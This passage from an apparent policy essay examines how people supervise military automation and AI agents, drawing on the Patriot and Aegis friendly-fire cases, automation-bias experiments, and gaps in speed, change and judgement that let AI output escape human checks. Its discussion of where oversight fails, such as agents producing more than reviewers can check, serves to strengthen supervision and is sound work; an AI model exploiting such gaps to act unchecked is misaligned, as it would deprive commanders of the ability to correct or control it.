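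Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software labels each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

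Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot air-defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

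Commanders then kept launchers on standby to give themselves a second look at each target. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News reported that the jet was on a bombing run near Karbala and that its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

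Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The new precaution had changed what a familiar order did, much as an incompatible update changes where a familiar classifier makes its errors.

### Crews trained to trust the system

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault the airmen didn't know about. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, when they should have been tailored to the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew saw little of the wider air picture. The crew were fully trained and followed the rules, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and hadn't focused on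 spotting false alarms.

A wider review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls. The identification system worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but there was none in this war.

The board's figures show why trust was a poor rule. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one for every 20,500. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only how rarely Patriot misjudged aircraft would have been far too confident in its missile classifications.

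Hawley argues that the Army had trained crews in routine when they needed judgement. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, which scientists later disputed, had made the Army complacent, and it cut training and lowered the experience level of crews. Training focused on certifying people for the duty roster, and assessment focused on whether they followed procedures correctly. The Army's own inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley concludes that it made crews brittle in the same way as the software, because both could handle only the situations somebody had prepared them for. He proposes giving crews difficult cases and teaching them how the software reaches its decisions, so that they learn when to doubt it.

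He wrote the first version of his warning in 1992, so he has a better claim than most critics to have seen this coming. But nobody compared crews trained his way with crews trained the old way. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information that could have contradicted the label identifying it as a missile. Better training might have persuaded them to wait, but waiting would have been dangerous if it had been a real missile. In the F/A-18 accident, the crew instead needed to know what the system would do in its current mode.

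*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such failures are design problems that operators can do little about once a system is in service. The Patriot case partly supports this, because no amount of crew training would have narrowed the missile criteria or given operators more ways to intervene in automatic mode. However, the Army chose that mode and the training that went with it.

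After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The military had gone from trusting the system too much to hardly using it. The Army later added checks before launch and put similar false tracks into training. But by 2017, Hawley reports, training was not much longer, operators still changed jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred when tests of new software did not follow the script.

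### The supervisor's lack of practice

The general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, had explained in 1983 why this is difficult. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* starts from the fact that designers can automate only what they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left with the rest, including situations nobody foresaw, and must watch the system and take over when it fails.

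Monitoring a machine is hard because people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour. And if designers installed the machine because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator may have no good way to check those decisions.

Taking over is hard because skills and knowledge fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be one. The machine also hands over when something has already gone wrong, just when the operator needs more skill than usual and has the least time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant can hide the problem because, unlike their successors, they learned the work by hand.

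In a hypothetical example, a system mislabels one track in 20,000, and a crew watches 50 tracks a shift. The crew will see an error about once every 400 shifts, so some operators will finish a posting without seeing one and will have learned from experience that checking is a waste of time.

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment, but later evidence supports parts of its argument. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that they had kept most of their hand-flying skill but navigated badly without their computer. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people over-relied more on consistently highly accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied.

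Accidents also fit the argument, though they usually have several causes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall, from which it never recovered. The pilots may have lost skill by relying on automation, but there were also so many cockpit alerts that it was very hard to understand what was happening.

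### Patriot compared with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system can also identify targets and fire without human input. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared how the two services used their systems.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Training and doctrine favoured human decisions |
| Automatic identification | One mode that labels tracks | Three functions that crews can switch on separately |
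| Training | React quickly and trust the system | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment could fail |
| Main accidents in the study | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

Several sailors work on identifying an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. These practices didn't prevent the worst accident, in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies shape automation bias and that neither approach removes the risk.

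The comparison suggests possible causes, but it can't show that doctrine or training made the difference. The two systems do different jobs, and nobody has published how many aircraft each one tracked, so there are no accident rates to compare. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it can't show how that crew was trained. Under its instructions, crews who are short of time and get no correct reply to an identification query must assume that the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew following that instruction might have fired on the Tornado too.

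A later accident further complicates the contrast. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), but its identification system had been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift, unaware of the fault, had just taken over and saw the jets as unknown contacts.

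*Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a false belief that this system and a data link were working. So a crew from the service that favours human decisions had still trusted its equipment too much. The crew had trusted the information people used to make their own decision, rather than a bad recommendation from Aegis, and hadn't updated its mental model of the equipment when the equipment changed.

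The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", which means crew members speaking up when something looks wrong. The cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea. One official told investigators that in two days of sailing together they never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

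To test whether doctrine matters, the Army or Navy could randomly assign crews to an automatic or a manual default and give them the same recorded air traffic, including both false tracks and real missiles. The real missiles are essential because a crew could avoid every friendly-fire accident by never shooting.

### What accident records leave out

Inquiries start from failures, so they can't show how often crews catch errors. Suppose Patriot had labelled 100 friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003 and crews had stopped 98 of the engagements. The accident record would be the same if it had mislabelled only two and crews had stopped neither engagement. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in 1991, but an army would need a full count of false tracks to measure how well its crews supervise the system.

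Secrecy makes the record less complete. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the *Gettysburg*. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

Early accounts can also point to the wrong system. When three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, US Central Command attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested another Patriot case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down.

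Patriot and Aegis also didn't learn from their crews. Their software changed only when engineers updated it, so the accidents can't show what happens when person and machine both adapt. The Boeing 737 Max is a closer parallel for model updates. Boeing added software to help keep the aircraft stable but didn't explain it well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots hadn't responded to the software's errors as Boeing had assumed they would. The makers of a system that retrains every month would have many more chances to misjudge how users will respond.

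### A little knowledge of AI

Experiments can count both the errors people catch and the errors they miss. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds each and some features partly hidden.

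In most rounds, people gave an answer, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, people received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with slightly higher scores were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

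A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers more likely to over-rely on AI. But the experiment compared different people at one time and didn't train anyone, so it can't show that learning a little about AI causes over-reliance. It also included few experts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up with future officers, reports that only 25 of the 9,000 people in the original experiment answered the knowledge questions correctly.

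### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the aircraft test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for factors such as age and AI background, they estimated that in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

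Cadets may have been better at the task than civilians. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but this doesn't settle the matter because skill has two opposing effects. Skilled people are less tempted to switch, but they also start with the right answer more often, and wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer.

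The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, and the AI should have been right in about half of them (258). If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, they already had the right answer in about 200 of those, which leaves about 60 in which they could reject correct advice. The paper counts 229 rejections, but most were probably rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed, so the figure is weak evidence of whether cadets undervalue AI.

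Cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Among the civilians, the figures were almost equal (11.7% and 11.4%). Armies could use this finding by showing operators how much testing each new version of a system has had.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The academy also selects its students, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. The test also doesn't show how reliance changes with experience, since each person did only ten rounds after the practice.

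### What soldiers say about AI

The cadets and civilians reported almost the same overall trust in AI on questionnaires (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Their trust scores alone would not have shown this difference. Answers to individual questions were more informative, with cadets more likely than civilians to see many benefits in AI but less likely to think it more accurate than people.

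Earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow similarly found that US military respondents trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. Sawant and colleagues (2022) interviewed soldiers about having AI agents as teammates. Interviews can reveal concerns that a questionnaire's designers didn't think of, which could help developers build systems that soldiers will use. But soldiers who say they would always check an AI's answer may not do so when they are tired.

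Working in a team may not solve this. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews often followed wrong cues from electronic checklists, and talked less before acting than crews with paper checklists. If AI has the same effect in a headquarters, staff may be less likely to challenge a bad recommendation, much as the *Gettysburg*'s crew lacked forceful backup.

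Hay warns that the Army doesn't know how strong automation bias will be in units under combat stress, and that civilian studies can't reproduce the fatigue and danger. He wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where it could compare how sleep-deprived and rested units respond when an AI system is wrong.

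## Supervising a system that learns faster than its supervisor

Even a well-rested, well-trained officer can fall behind an AI system. The machine may produce work faster than the officer can check it, which is a speed gap. It may change faster than the officer can relearn where it fails, which is a change gap. Or it may become so much better at the work that the officer can't tell a good answer from a bad one, which is a judgement gap. These gaps affect different parts of a simple formula:

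- share of errors caught = share of output checked × share of errors recognised

The speed gap reduces the share of the machine's output that an officer can check. The change gap reduces the share of errors the officer recognises until they learn the new ones, and the judgement gap reduces it for longer. Suppose one officer checks 11% of the output and recognises 80% of the errors in that portion, thereby catching about 9% of all errors. Nine officers could check almost everything and catch about 80%. If the work is so advanced that they recognise only 30% of the errors they check, nine officers would catch about 30%, and a tenth with the same training would add almost nothing.

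### More output than people can check

Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command gave the clearest military example of the gap in speed between AI systems and people. Ceder reports that he said an agent did in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, an agent working every day would do 21 months of one officer's work in a week.

Suppose that checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person needs to do it. This is an assumption, as the command hasn't published a figure. Checking a week's output then takes 2.1 months, or about nine weeks, so full review needs about nine people per agent. A single reviewer would see about 11% of the output. The result depends heavily on the assumption:

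| Checking time, as a share of the time to do the work | Reviewers needed per agent | Share one reviewer can check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.9 | 100% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 22% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 11% |
| 25% | 23 | 4% |

The most direct remedy is to make the agent's reports easier to check. An agent that reports an intruder can attach the log entries it relied on, so an analyst may be able to confirm the finding in minutes. A report that there is no intruder is much harder to confirm, because the analyst would have to repeat the search. Relying on quick checks could therefore leave almost no supervision of the cases where the agent misses an intruder.

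When full review would take too many people, the usual answer is to check a random sample. This measures the error rate, but it doesn't stop errors in the output nobody checked, and it often misses rare faults. If one output in 500 has a serious error, someone who checks 110 outputs has about a 20% chance of seeing one. Sampling suits work like sorting old records, where a unit can correct mistakes later. For actions that can't be undone, such as shutting down a server during an operation, people should check every one and spend their remaining time on a random sample of the rest. Somebody other than the agent has to decide which actions belong in each group.

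Targeting can leave even less time. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If an independent check of each target took half an hour, 21 people would have to work around the clock. In the early days of the war, US forces also struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't clear whether AI had any part in that decision, but a quick check could have missed the error, because a reviewer who only compared the target with its label would have found that they matched.

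### New versions between two tests

More reviewers won't close a change gap, because all of them may be looking for the old version's errors. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, gave a measure of the pace of change in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It found that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and "complete" means that the model succeeds half the time. At that rate, the growth since an operator's last test would be:

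| Months since the last test | Growth in task length |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 10 times |

An operator who is tested once a year could thus qualify on a system that handles half-hour jobs and, a year later, supervise one that handles five-hour jobs. The system may then work much longer before a person checks its work, and the operator has never been tested on supervising it that way, though jobs ten times as long won't necessarily bring ten times as many new faults.

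The pace may change. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though the November figure shows no sign of one. The measure also mostly covers software tasks, so it may be a poor guide to how well a drone can recognise camouflaged vehicles.

The Pentagon wants these improvements to reach its forces quickly. The Department of War's January memorandum makes deploying new models within 30 days of their release a "primary procurement criterion". Army aviators, for example, have flight assessments only once a year. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon guidance on the practice took effect on 8 September 2026, so other military software may also begin to change faster.

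How much this matters depends on how long people take to learn a new version. Suppose a crew needs six weeks of ordinary work to find out where it fails, or one week if the crew first takes a two-day requalification course. Both figures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured this in a military unit.

| Time between updates | Year spent with outdated knowledge, no course | With a course | Course days per year |
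|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 weeks | 100% | 25% | 26 |
| 13 weeks | 46% | 8% | 8 |
| 26 weeks | 23% | 4% | 4 |
| 52 weeks | 12% | 2% | 2 |

With monthly updates, a crew never catches up without a course, and the course takes up about a tenth of the crew's working days. Quarterly updates look manageable on these figures.

### Freezing, batching and requalifying

The simplest way to avoid relearning is to freeze a version for a fixed period, such as a deployment, so that the crew fights with the system it trained on. The obvious drawback is lost capability, and the memorandum rejects models that are "months or years old". Freezing also protects less than it seems to. *An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (Cruickshank, 2023) points out that fielded models need periodic maintenance because the conditions that produce their data change. A classifier can start making new kinds of error when the enemy changes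 its camouflage, even if the software stays the same. A frozen model also gives the enemy more time to find its weaknesses.

Approving updates in batches, perhaps twice a year, is a compromise. Testers can examine one combined version, and crews relearn the system twice a year instead of twelve times. But each change is larger, and new errors are harder to trace to one update. The cursor experiments can't show whether a few big changes are better than many small ones, because they varied only the size of each change. Urgent security fixes would need an exception. I expect vendors and programme offices would describe more and more updates as urgent if that got them approved faster, so somebody independent should approve the exceptions.

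Requalifying a crew after an update deals with the change gap most directly, because it shows whether the crew can spot the new errors. It takes time and examiners, so it can't follow every minor fix. A sensible way to decide when it is needed would be to compare the old and new versions on the same stored tasks. The crew would retest if the new version fails where users had learned to trust the old one, while a short briefing may be enough for a compatible update. Cruickshank suggests including user training in the Army's new equipment training, and wants uniformed technicians who can check a model's performance on new data. These technicians could also compare the versions.

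The seller shouldn't decide alone whether soldiers need retraining after an update. In a paper summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, Shannon Beers argues that Boeing left its new 737 Max software out of the flight manuals to avoid the cost and delay of simulator training. A company that promises delivery within 30 days would have a similar reason to call a change minor.

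### When the machine is the better judge

None of these measures helps much if the supervisor can't judge the system's work. Freezing a version of the system stops it from learning, but the supervisor can still lose skill.

A supervisor who is worse than the machine can also do harm by overruling it. Suppose a system decides whether tracks are missiles or aircraft and is right 97% of the time. An officer working alone is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases they disagree 218 times, and the officer is right in only 24 of those. If the officer overrules the machine every time they disagree, the team's accuracy falls from the machine's 97% to 80%.

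The officer is still useful if a disagreement with the machine leads to a closer look instead of an automatic override. If new information, such as a second radar's view, settles all 218 disagreements correctly, the only remaining errors are the six cases where both were wrong, and accuracy rises to 99.4%. This works only if the officer forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer. It also requires new information, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little.

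The same example shows why human skill still matters even when the machine is more accurate. If the officer's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the disagreements that need a second look rise from 218 to 406, and the errors that neither notices double from 6 to 12.

Plans are harder to supervise than radar tracks because two different plans can both be good. A staff officer can still check parts of a plan, such as fuel, distances and timings, without being able to write a better one. A headquarters can also have the system plan past operations with known outcomes, provided the model hasn't learned about them in training. Neither method shows whether an unfamiliar idea will work against a live opponent. If nobody can judge that, the commander can try the idea first in a simulation or on a small scale, or decline to use it.

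### Widening delegation in stages

Task Force Lexington already lets agents do more as they perform well. This approach is attractive because it bases an agent's freedom on its record. It also needs no new equipment, because a commander can limit a system that is technically able to do more. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but has been used with an operator who makes the final decision to attack (Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

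Updates weaken staged delegation because the agent's record describes the old version. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one task in 1,000, people have to watch it do about 3,000 tasks without a serious error. At 20 tasks a day, that takes 150 working days, or about seven months. If a new version arrives every three months, no version finishes the trial. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 takes only about 300 tasks, or 15 working days, so staged delegation can keep up with frequent updates where occasional errors are acceptable.

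Part of the old version's record may still apply to the new one. If both give the same answers on a large file of stored tasks, there is some reason to trust the new version with similar tasks. Where the answers differ, the new version should go back a stage, with less freedom to act, until people have checked the differences. Busy units will resent this, since the new version may well be better. But if a commander skips the step during a crisis, the least tested version will be doing the most unsupervised work.

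### What soldiers should still do alone

Dorothy Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that commanders set a "competence line" in advance. They would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to do through human-machine teaming, and which skills soldiers must have without any machine. They would also identify where human judgement has to guard against bad AI output, then train and assess soldiers against those choices. Reid reasons that soldiers will have to fight when systems are wrong, unavailable or not good enough.

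An intelligence section might let software sort routine images, have analysts and software assess possible launchers together, and require every analyst to find vehicles in raw images without software. It would then need a separate test for each task: an audit of the software's sorting, a scored team exercise with some planted errors, and an unaided test for analysts.

The proposal usefully makes the choice explicit and leaves it to someone who knows the unit's mission. A fixed division of work also prevents the slide into total dependence in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

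But commanders and soldiers change posts. If one battalion keeps manual route planning and another drops it, a sergeant who moves between them may lack a skill the new unit depends on. The Army could avoid this by setting a minimum list of skills to keep for each job and letting commanders add to it. The three groups of tasks also overlap. An officer probably learns to judge a machine's plan partly by having written plans, so officers may need to keep practicing a task unaided even after a machine takes it over. Commanders would also have to review the division of tasks after any update that changed what the system could do.

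Soldiers would keep the skills needed for the tasks assigned to them by drilling without the machine. Michael Brode, in a 2025 thesis summarised by Air University, similarly wants operators to train both with and without automation, so that they know when to override it and can carry on if it fails. The usual objection is that unaided drills take time from practising with equipment that will work on most days. In the first section's invented example, analysts scored 90 with the machine and 61 without it. If they worked alone one day in ten, their average would fall to about 87. They could avoid most of that loss by labelling the images themselves first, then running the machine over them before the results go out. This takes longer, but it also gives the analysts immediate feedback.

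Current policy might discourage such drills. The Department of War's memorandum orders a review of funding for exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI", and bases decisions about future AI funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. A morning of training without AI counts as low usage. Units could reduce the risk to their funding by holding the drill within a larger exercise that does use AI, but exempting unaided tests from the review and the funding measures would be simpler.

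### Practice in moral judgement

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgement, like the general competence in Reid's line, is a skill that can fade. She draws on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, which holds that people become fair or courageous through practice rather than by learning rules. They act in situations that call for fairness or courage, and get better at seeing what each situation requires. If autonomous systems take over decisions about the use of force, soldiers get less of this practice, and the profession may lose the people who know how to make such decisions well.

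An army that keeps a person in charge for moral reasons relies on that person's judgement. It isn't obvious how someone who has only ever approved a machine's recommendations would have developed that judgement.

One reply to Vallor is that robots could in some conditions follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, because they don't feel fear or anger and needn't protect themselves. Ronald Arkin, a robotics researcher, had argued this before Vallor's paper. If he is right, fewer civilians might die even as soldiers' judgement weakened. Vallor's concern would still apply to whoever decides when to use the robots and what to do in situations the rules don't cover.

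Another reply is that combat is a poor way to learn moral judgment. Most soldiers make few decisions about lethal force, get little reliable feedback, and may learn brutality as easily as restraint. Armies already teach these decisions through case discussions and exercises, and could use them more. In a 2019 Confucian response to Vallor, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong suggested that rituals could help people cultivate moral character even as they deal more with machines. A ritual for approving an attack might require an officer to state aloud who could be harmed, though officers could come to recite the words without thinking.

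The evidence doesn't settle whether using AI weakens officers' moral judgement, because the trials of doctors, pilots and students measured technical skill. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to think ahead. Moral judgement is more like thinking ahead, but this is only an analogy. An army could test the question by having officers assess the expected harm and military advantage of hypothetical attacks without AI, before and after a year of using it. Experienced commanders and lawyers would mark the answers blind. They would often disagree, so the test would be rough.

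### What the rules require

The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security explains that this phrase has no formal definition and doesn't require constant control by an operator.

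The directive's requirements for testing and training are more concrete:

- Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, later changes need testing too. This includes regression tests, which check that new software hasn't damaged critical safety features.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.
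- The services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do, and must review that training periodically.

These rules deal with part of the change gap. A regression test can show that an updated system still obeys a command to stop, but the system may make new errors where the crew doesn't look for them. The directive requires periodic reviews of training, but it doesn't require retesting the crew after an update.

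It also covers only weapons and exempts cyberspace capabilities. It therefore doesn't apply to Task Force Lexington's agents or most planning software, although they are among the systems that change fastest.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. By early December no new text appeared to be public, so the 2023 version seems to be the current one. Yearly reviews are an improvement on the ten years between the first two versions, but Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, said it was written to adapt to new technologies. A rule that set triggers for retesting without naming particular kinds of model would probably last longer than one that described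 the technology.

Congress may also put some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a bill that a Senate committee approved in June. Covered systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which accident inquiries leave out. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as expected, but the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

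The office responsible for the Pentagon's responsible-AI work is already short of staff. As of February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished by April, according to a government audit described by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Such an office will find it hard to approve updates every month, whatever the rules require.

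NATO's rules are more general. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under reliability, AI must have clearly defined uses and be tested and assured throughout its life. Under governability, people must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Lifelong testing clearly includes testing after updates, but the principles leave the details to members' procedures and don't set a schedule for retesting users.

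### The case for not waiting

Many of these safeguards slow an army down, and an opponent may not adopt them. The Department of War's memorandum argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Rounds likewise said that policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing.

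This argument is strong in air defence, where a crew that insists on checking everything may be killed before it finishes. Delay also adds risk when the new version is safer than the old one. And if an enemy has learned to fool a model, replacing that model quickly protects the soldiers who rely on it.

It is weaker as an argument against retraining crews, most of which can happen before a battle. Whether to wait for it is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose a new version would raise a trained crew's score by 4 points, an untrained crew takes six weeks to learn it, and a course removes that learning period. The longest delay worth accepting for the course is then:

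- break-even delay = 6 weeks × (1 − untrained crew's gain ÷ trained crew's gain)

If the untrained crew's score rises by 2 points immediately, the break-even delay is three weeks. If it falls by 3 points, as in the first section's example of a bad update, waiting up to ten and a half weeks is worthwhile. An army could estimate both numbers by giving the new version to a few crews first. The calculation weights all weeks equally, so a unit that expects to fight tomorrow would have to give the next few days much more weight.

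Moving fast can also cause more delay later. After Patriot's second friendly-fire accident, restrictions on its use effectively took it out of the war. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. His argument applies to tests that find faults or teach crews something, but not to a two-month wait for approval.

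The memorandum calls on the department to "weaponize learning speed" and orders monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI. Those reports could also include how many weeks crews take to recognise a new version's errors. A programme that shortened this time could deliver updates more often and still give crews time to learn each version's errors.
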